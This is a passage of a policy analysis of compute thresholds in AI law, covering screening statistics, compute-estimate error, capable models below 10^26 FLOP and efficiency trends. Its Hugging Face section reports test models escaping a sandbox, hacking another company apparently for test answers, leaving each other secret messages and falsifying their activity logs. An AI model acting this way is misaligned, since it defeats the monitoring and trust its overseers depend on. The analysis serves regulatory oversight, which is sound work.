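- Sensitivity: 12/20 = 60%
- Specificity: 962/980 = 98.2%
- Precision: 12/30 = 40%
- Accuracy, the share of all models that the rule puts in the right tier: (12 + 962)/1,000 = 97.4%

A rule that flags nothing is even more accurate than the screening rule. It classifies all 980 harmless models correctly and all 20 dangerous ones incorrectly, for an accuracy of 98 percent. When 98 percent of models are harmless, accuracy mostly measures how well a rule classifies harmless models. Some statisticians average sensitivity and specificity instead. By that measure, the screening rule scores 79 percent and the rule that flags nothing scores 50 percent, the same as a coin toss.

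Compute helps identify models in the target class in this example. A model picked at random has a 2 percent chance of belonging to that class, compared with 40 percent for a flagged model and 0.8 percent (8/970) for an unflagged one. A regulator with the staff to examine 30 models would find 12 dangerous ones by following the rule and, on average, fewer than one by choosing models at random.

The general formula for precision shows how much of this depends on the base rate *b*:

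precision = sensitivity × *b* / [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)].

If the base rate falls tenfold, to 0.2 percent, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 20 of 10,000 models are dangerous and the rule still catches 12. But it also flags about 183 of the 9,980 harmless models (1.8 percent). Precision falls from 40 percent to 12/195, or about 6 percent. A company whose model is flagged can then fairly reply that about 15 of every 16 flagged models are harmless. To keep precision at 40 percent, the rule would need a specificity of 99.8 percent.

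In the comparison of lists, a lower base rate did not change precision because the extra models were all small. The rule flagged none of them, so specificity rose. Here the extra models are spread over the range of compute like the original ones, so the rule flags some of them and precision falls. Precision will also fall as more developers train with over 10^26 FLOP, unless a good share of the new large models are dangerous too.

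### What small numbers allow

A rule that catches 12 of 20 dangerous models has an estimated sensitivity of 60 percent, but 20 is a small sample, and the same process could easily have produced 10 catches or 14. If the analyst had examined every existing dangerous model, 60 percent would be the exact sensitivity for those models. It would still be only an estimate of how the rule will do with future models, which is what a legislator wants to know.

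The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives a range of plausible values. For an observed share *p* among *n* cases, its ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the top line comes to 0.696 ± 0.235 and the bottom line to 1.192, so the interval runs from 39 to 78 percent. The same data are thus compatible with a rule that misses three dangerous models in five and with one that misses about one in five.

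| Measure | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 12/20 = 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Precision | 12/30 = 40% | 25% to 58% |
| Specificity | 962/980 = 98.2% | 97.1% to 98.8% |

Specificity is the most precisely estimated of the three because there are many harmless models. Sensitivity, which matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe, rests on the fewest cases. A competing rule that caught 15 of 20 similar models would have an interval of 53 to 89 percent, which overlaps the first rule's interval so much that the data could not show which rule is better. Estimating a sensitivity near 60 percent to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 92 dangerous models, more than exist so far.

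Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat each model as an independent draw. A few companies train most of the leading models, and a company that reaches a dangerous ability with little compute will probably do so again with its next model. If the 20 models carried only as much information as 10 independent ones, the interval would run from 31 to 83 percent.

A rule that has missed no dangerous models so far may still have a substantial miss rate if it has been tested on only a few. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* dangerous models is (1 − *m*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5 percent when *m* is about 3/*n*, so a miss rate of up to roughly 3/*n* remains plausible when no misses have been seen. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if a rule catches all of 20 dangerous models, its miss rate could still be about 15 percent (14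 percent by the exact formula). To show that it misses fewer than 1 percent, a rule would have to catch about 300 dangerous models in a row, which is more than the total number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 in Epoch's median forecast.

The same arithmetic applies to spot checks below the threshold, the remedy for verification bias. Suppose a regulator tests a random 60 of the 970 unflagged models and finds none dangerous. Up to 3/60, or 5 percent, of the unflagged models could still be dangerous, or about 48 models. If the rule caught 12 dangerous models and missed 48, its sensitivity would be 20 percent, even though the spot check found none.

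### When the compute figure is wrong

So far the calculation has treated each model's compute as known. The developer knows it, and the legal duty depends on the true figure, but an outside analyst checking the rule has to estimate it. Epoch AI grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 ("confident"), 10 ("likely") or 30 ("speculative") in either direction. Even the widest range may be too narrow for some models, since *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) puts the possible error at a factor of 30 or more.

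Suppose that an analyst knows exactly which chips a company used and for how long: 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. The estimate is

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit, because each number takes up less memory. Developers typically achieve between 20 and 60 percent of this peak. The run comes to 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision and 20 percent of peak, and 2.6 × 10^26 at 8-bit precision and 60 percent. An analyst who does not know the precision and the percentage of peak achieved therefore cannot say whether the model is above the American threshold.

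The closer an estimate is to the threshold, the more often it puts the model on the wrong side. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that Epoch's bands contain the true value 90% of the time, and that the analyst has no other information about the model.

| Estimated compute (FLOP) | Confident (3×) | Likely (10×) | Speculative (30×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 15% | 31% | 37% |
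| 5 × 10^26 | 1% | 12% | 22% |
| 1 × 10^27 | under 0.1% | 5% | 13% |

Each cell gives the chance that the model's true compute is below 10^26 FLOP. By symmetry, the top row also gives the chance that a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above that threshold. Many models are this close to a threshold. Of the 25 models above 10^25 FLOP for which Epoch had an estimate in mid-2025, nine were estimated at less than twice that threshold.

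Inflection-2.5, one of the nine, shows how much judgement such a list involves. The start-up Inflection said that it had trained the model with 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4. Using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24, below the European threshold. But the model outperformed its predecessor, for which Inflection had reported 10^25, so Epoch assumed that it had used at least as much compute and entered 10^25. The legal presumption applies only above 10^25, so it would not cover a model at exactly that figure.

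Errors in compute estimates usually inflate the count of models above a high threshold, because there tend to be more models just below it than just above it. Suppose 40 models are a little below 10^26 FLOP and 10 are a little above, and a quarter of each group gets an estimate on the wrong side. The analyst then wrongly places ten models above the threshold and two or three below it, and so counts 17 or 18 above it instead of 10.

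When a developer discloses neither hardware nor data, Epoch may infer compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute, leaving each out in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors this large can move a model across the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B, trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 at 2.0 × 10^25. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, which include many of the newest models, because their scores also depend on how much computing they use to answer.

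Inferring compute from scores also distorts the error rates. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and an unusually efficient developer reaches the target class with 3 × 10^25 FLOP while most of its rivals need 2 × 10^26 for the same scores. An analyst who works backwards from the scores will estimate that the model used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP and record it as caught, when the rule actually missed it. The method therefore tends to hide capable models that fall below a compute threshold, and it makes compute look like a better guide to capability than it is.

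An analyst can avoid this by leaving out compute figures that come from scores, and can allow for the remaining errors by calculating each rate twice. In the 1,000-model example, suppose three of the 12 caught models and two of the eight missed ones are too close to the line to place. Sensitivity is 9/20, or 45 percent, if all five are below the line, and 14/20, or 70 percent, if all five are above it. Having only 20 cases adds further uncertainty to that range.

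## Finding the misses: capable models below the line

To document a miss, someone has to show that a model belongs to the target class and that its training compute was below the line. For the leading closed models, the compute figure is usually missing. Several developers of open-weight models publish enough to calculate the compute, but testers have put less effort into measuring those models' dangerous abilities.

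### Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

The best evidence of misses under the American laws is Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, so they belong to the frontier target. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that links to a follow-up message from McCandlish, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. California counts later training towards the 10^26, so if he had meant only the main run, some of these models could still have been above the legal line.

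McCandlish did not name the models or say how many make up "most". Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the forum post, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models being above the line, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it. If he is right, the line catches the company's strongest models but misses the next strongest.

The statement also covers only released models. On the same day, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run. The charts include three unreleased models, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the latest, from November, scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. Nobody can work out legal compute totals from these curves,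 because better data and methods also lower the loss and because, as Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

There is some reason to believe McCandlish, who acknowledged that the disclosure would hurt Anthropic competitively and used it to argue for a lower line, 10^25, that he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. A reputation for efficient training has commercial value, but that is a weak reason to doubt him about which side of the line Anthropic's models are on.

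His statement implies that at least two frontier models fall below the line, which limits the rule's sensitivity. Suppose, generously, that every model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model the rule is meant to catch. Sensitivity is then the number of models above the line divided by the sum of that number and the misses. The table uses 10 and 30 for the number of models above the line, matching the conservative and median forecasts for the end of 2026.

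| Frontier models missed | Highest possible sensitivity, 10 above the line | Highest possible sensitivity, 30 above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 94% |
| 5 | 67% | 86% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 33% | 60% |

A fairly good rule could still produce two misses. For the lower rows to apply, there would have to be either many frontier models from Anthropic or similar misses at other companies. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he said he cannot see their training data. If he is right, the misses may be concentrated at Anthropic.

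McCandlish's statement is only suggestive evidence that models with dangerous capabilities fell below the line. A model that advances the frontier in general ability is a good candidate for a dangerous-capability evaluation, but McCandlish did not say how the models below the line had performed on one.

Misses matter even when the developer is covered. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers Anthropic if the company has trained any model above the line, but the safety framework, the transparency reports and the duty to report incidents apply only to a developer's frontier models. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier model under the law, however capable it is, so Anthropic may apply its framework to that model but does not have to. The public cannot easily tell which models are covered, because a transparency report need not state training compute.

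### Open-weight models

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its earlier models to calculate their training compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the European line and a thirtieth of the American one. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by training V3 further. The further training took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as training V3 had.

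R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models then available, on competition mathematics, and scored somewhat lower on difficult science questions. Whether R1 was a frontier model therefore depends on how closely the definition requires a model to match the strongest ones. It also counts as a miss only in hindsight, because California's law was still a year from taking effect. But R1's compute figure is much more certain than that of any closed model, and it clearly shows that a model near the frontier could be far below both lines.

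DeepSeek's successors could grow considerably and remain below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model with twice V3's active parameters and twice its training tokens would use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. European law would presume that it posed systemic risk, but the American laws would not cover it. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would need about 450 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold.

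A miss is harder to correct when the weights are public. If a regulator finds that a closed model is dangerous, its developer can withdraw it or restrict access, but copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation and their holders can train them further. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that countless such models are already available, many from overseas, and that nobody fully understands their behaviour or risks. Regulators do have one advantage with these models, because testers can examine them without asking permission.

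### Specialised biology models

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its drafters evidently expected a model that works with genes or proteins to become dangerous at a much smaller scale than a chatbot. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois kept only the general threshold.

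Two well-known models would have been above the order's lower line. EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version of its protein model, ESM3. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Treating each nucleotide as a token gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both totals are at least 45 times smaller than 10^26 FLOP.

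These models are better described as candidates for testing than as misses. Low compute is not enough to count either as a miss, because someone would also have to show that it gives real help to a weapon-maker. The Evo 2 team tried to prevent such help by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

Lowering the general compute threshold would probably not bring specialized biological models into the upper tier, because SB 53 covers only foundation models. A model trained only on DNA is arguably too narrow to qualify, however much compute is used to train it. The law lists expert-level help with biological weapons first among its catastrophic risks, so its definition may exclude tools that could contribute to a harm it was written to prevent. Covering such tools would require a separate category, as in the 2023 order.

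### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

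He meant the threshold for reporting an incident, not the compute threshold. The incident could have fallen outside the reporting requirement because of how the law defines a frontier model, because at least one of the models was unreleased, or because of how the law defines a critical safety incident.

It is not publicly known whether either model had exceeded 10^26 operations. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how its practices align with SB 53, so it evidently considers itself a covered developer, but the framework does not show whether each model is covered. Under SB 53, a developer becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to take past the line, but a model is a frontier model only if it "was trained" with that much compute. A developer could therefore argue that a model that escaped halfway through training did not yet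 qualify.

The models' unreleased status does not explain the outcome. The California Legislature's text requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, but it requires incident reports whether or not the model is deployed. The state's reporting form must include whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model.

That leaves the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories.

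| Reportable incident under SB 53 | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering or theft, that results in death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
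| Deception of the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the fourth category can apply when no one has been harmed. It excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. There is some evidence of deception in a late August report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which came more than two weeks after Snow gave his assessment. According to Mission Local, the groups reported that the models had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could still argue that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the emergency office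 has since said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

McCandlish gave a different explanation. IT之家 reports him as saying that the incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 FLOP line alone. That could be true only if the models were below the line, and he says he does not know other companies' training data. Even if they were, lowering the line to 10^25 would not have been enough, because the incident would still have had to fit one of the four categories. Removing the injury requirement from the third category would have made the hack reportable as long as one of the models involved was above 10^26 FLOP.

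The incident therefore should not count as a miss of the compute line. If the models were above the line, the rule caught them, and the failure involved a duty that applies after classification. Critics who cite the hack as proof that 10^26 is too high are blaming the threshold for a failure in another part of the law.

The distinction affects what a reform can achieve. Suppose that 90 percent of serious incidents involve models above the line, and that the definition covers 20 percent of those incidents. The state receives reports of at most 18 percent of serious incidents (0.9 × 0.2). Lowering the line to cover every model involved raises that to 20 percent, if the definition works equally well for the added models. Leaving the line in place and widening the definition to cover 80 percent of incidents raises it from 18 to 72 percent.

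California legislators deliberately narrowed both the models covered and the incidents that count. According to a September 2025 Assembly committee analysis, amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns. Another analysis from the Legislature lists a change that limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm.

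The loss of information is serious for a law like SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to guide later policy, and advises California to make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The public learned about this hack from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these escapes triggered the law either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

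### The proposed repairs and the SB 1047 veto

OpenAI's own proposal addresses the definition of an incident and the stage of development. It asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*) for conduct that could defeat an outside party's security controls and expose its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face hack and does not depend on injury. Because the proposal concerns frontier models, it would leave models below the compute line uncovered. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an industry executive says such requirements could protect established companies from smaller competitors but may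 also be necessary.

The state's proposals are broader. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. It recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and an emergency power to shut models down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. If the Legislature applied those standards to every AI company, at least some duties would no longer depend on compute and would cover capable models below 10^26 FLOP.

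Wiener, who also wrote the vetoed bill SB 1047, argues that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He has a good case on the definition of an incident. The bill would have required developers to report each safety incident affecting a covered model to the Attorney General. Such incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. But SB 1047 used the same 10^26 line and, according to a California Assembly analysis from the time, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Wiener's claim is correct only if at least one of OpenAI's models met both criteria.

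Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 on the grounds that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security". He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. McCandlish's disclosure partly supports this warning, because a threshold based on size did leave out frontier models. The warning about specialised models remains untested, since nobody has publicly shown that a biology model below the threshold is dangerous in the relevant sense. Newsom's objection also applies to the law he signed a year later, which uses the same compute threshold.

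### How to search for misses

The documented misses became known because a company chose to disclose information or had already published its model's specifications. These cases show that misses exist, but a regulator has to test models below the line systematically to learn how many there are.

A simple random sample is fair but wasteful, because most of the models it selects will be weak. A better design is to group the models by how likely they are to be dangerous and test a larger share of the likelier groups. Testers examine either every model in a group or a random selection, then divide the number of dangerous models they find by the share tested to estimate how many the group contains.

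Suppose a regulator lists 300 general-purpose models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. It puts a model in the first group if the model used more than 10^25 FLOP or scores as well on general benchmarks as some model above the legal line. It splits the rest into two groups at 10^24 FLOP.

| Group | Models | Tested | Dangerous models found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, or high benchmark scores | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
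| Other models from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 80 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Other models below 10^24 FLOP | 180 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The 80 tests give an estimate of 18 misses. If the rule catches 12 dangerous models above the line, it catches 12 of an estimated 30, a sensitivity of 40 percent. A simple random sample of 80 would have found about five of the 18 misses. The estimate scaled up from that sample would typically have been off by about seven models, compared with about five for the grouped design.

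The zero in the last row is the weakest part of the estimate. The first 20 models tested in that group were harmless, but by the rule of three, up to 15 percent of the group, or 27 models, could still be dangerous. If 27 were, sensitivity would be only 12/57, or 21 percent. The regulator could spend next year's tests mainly on this group. It should not drop the group after these first results, since the benchmark scores would miss a small specialised model. Biology models need their own list, because most of them would not appear among general-purpose models.

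Incident reports offer a second way to find misses, and comparing them with test results gives a rough estimate of how many misses remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Suppose testing identifies 12 dangerous models below the line, and incident reports identify 8, of which 4 are among the 12. Testing has then found half of the models in the incident reports. If it has also found half of all misses, the total is 12 × 8/4, or 24, of which 16 are known. This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. In practice, a popular model is more likely both to attract testers and to cause a reported incident, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

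California has only part of what this second method requires. The California Legislature's text lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. It encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models that are not frontier models, so most misses would be recorded only if a developer chose to report them.

Testers also need access that the developer does not control. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked. A developer that can set such limits after a public hack could set tighter ones for a routine test of a model that the law does not cover. Two California laws signed in 2026 may help supply suitable testers. According to the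 Governor of California, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. To test a closed model below the line, those testers would still need the developer's consent or a new legal power to demand access.

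## How efficient training, distillation and inference lower the compute a capable model needs

Misses become more common as developers learn to reach the same capability with less training compute. They can improve their training methods and data, train on the outputs of a stronger model, or let the finished model compute for longer when it answers. Each method lets a model stay below a fixed compute threshold even if its abilities once took far more training compute to reach. How much sensitivity the rule loses depends on whether its target is absolute, like the pass mark on a test for dangerous capabilities, or relative, like the European definition of high-impact capabilities, which shifts as the best models improve.

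### The decay formula

Suppose that the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor *g* each year. If a developer needs *R* FLOP today, then after *t* years

required compute = *R* / *g*^*t*.

If a capability takes *R* FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln *g* years and reaches a legal threshold *L* in ln(*R*/*L*) / ln *g* years. At *g* = 3, a tenfold fall takes 2.1 years. A capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would reach the American threshold of 10^26 in about 1.5 years and the European threshold of 10^25 in about 3.6. Once the requirement falls below a threshold, a developer could build a model with that capability and stay in the lower tier.

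Better algorithms let a developer keep a capable model under a compute threshold, while cheaper chips push models over it by letting a developer with a fixed budget afford more operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates algorithmic efficiency, which is how well a model performs for a given number of operations, from hardware price performance, which is how many operations a dollar buys. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Falling training costs are therefore poor evidence that capable models are falling below the threshold. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but part of that saving came from cheaper chips and would not have moved the classifier relative to a threshold in FLOP.

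### How researchers estimate the rate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published or newly measured scores for predicting text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

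loss = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β,

where the other letters are constants fitted to the data. They then let *N* and *D* grow by a fixed percentage with each year of publication, so that a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. These growth rates measure progress in efficiency. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute, which is proportional to their product, would double every 1/(1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months.

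The fitted halving time for required compute was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, required compute fell about 2.7-fold a year, or tenfold in 2.3 years, with a range of 1.2 to 4 years for the tenfold fall. The estimate covers only the main training run and leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts.

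In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho revisited the evidence and criticized his own paper for assuming that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

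Another approach is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with successively less compute, and fit a trend line to them. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) for models from 2023 to 2025, including later training. The median fall across capability levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

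These lines are often based on only a few models. Ho and colleagues tried the same approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found annual compute reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median around 10. They called the method quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 244-million-fold improvement if compounded over twelve months.

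The approach also follows only the record-setters at each level. Its rate can predict when the first miss will appear, since one efficient developer is enough, but it is too fast for predicting when misses will become common, because most developers lag behind the record.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by METR's time horizon rather than by benchmarks of general ability. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimates how fast compute would have had to grow to produce the observed growth in time horizon if methods had stayed the same, then subtracts the actual growth in compute. The remainder is an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year. This figure includes gains from later training, but the conversion from compute to time horizon relies on only two model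 families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that efficiency improves over time by the same factor for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with known improvements removed and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. After adding published estimates for improvements they could not test, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, whereas the 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

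Most of the difference seems to come from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the typical large training run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives a total gain from all improvements of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and a better balance between parameters and training data accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

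If this is right, the choice of baseline can determine the measured rate of efficiency growth. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern mixture-of-experts design. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, because the models get bigger, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold, so the growth rate on that baseline is zero. A legislator needs the rate relative to the methods in use when the threshold was set. A rate measured against methods that developers abandoned years ago would add misses to the forecast that may never occur.

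The experiments were small, with at most 29 million parameters per model, and the extrapolation from the LSTM runs spans about five orders of magnitude. They also covered innovations only up to 2023 and did not test improvements in data, which may matter more than algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the two would give 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall, with a gain of 7.9-fold against a predicted 21.7-fold. An analyst who multiplies separately reported gains will therefore overestimate the number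 of misses.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, a developer with little compute gets less than the headline rate, which partly supports the use of compute thresholds. But developers just below 10^26 FLOP, who are best placed to avoid a threshold there, would get nearly the full saving. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design might reduce the compute needed by only about a tenth at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of four at 10^25 FLOP. The pattern could also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to do large runs, and that a lasting limit on compute could turn their attention to small ones.

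Evidence from 2026 points to continuing gains near the frontier. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributed much of the recent rise in AI ability to better algorithms, which let a model do more with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives loss figures for 13 of the company's models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and then. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so the faster fall can't be attributed to efficiency alone, but it suggests that an efficiency rate measured up to 2023 may be a poor guide to 2027.

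| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Time for a tenfold fall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years | Small runs, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | Main training run, 2012–2023, extrapolated |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | Main training run, 2012–2023 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | Later training included |
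| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year | All training |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months | Record-setting models, 2023–2025 |

Epoch AI's 80 percent interval around its best guess runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. Several other estimates fall between 3-fold and 6-fold, including the doubling every 4.5 months assumed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Their agreement is partly accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known figures of 3-fold to 4-fold a year measure different things, and that one of them is about the cost of running models rather than training them. Regulators would be sensible to test a rule at several rates, since a tenfold fall in the compute needed takes 3.3 years at 2-fold a year but only one year at 10-fold.

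Long extrapolations are much less reliable. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that sustains 10^14 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the formula gives 9.4 years at *g* = 3 and 4.5 years at *g* = 10 before one card could train it in a year. Both figures assume that the gains carry over to very small runs, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues call into question.

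### Old capabilities for many, new ones for a few

Greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and lets each developer reach a higher level with the compute it already has (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues adapted this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

If a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today, and three developers can use up to 10^27, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, only the largest can produce it. If the requirement falls threefold a year and the developers' compute limits stay the same, the middle developer can produce it in 4.2 years and the smallest in 8.4. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, they can do so in two and four years. By the time the middle developer reaches this capability, the largest can produce capabilities that would take 10^29 FLOP today.

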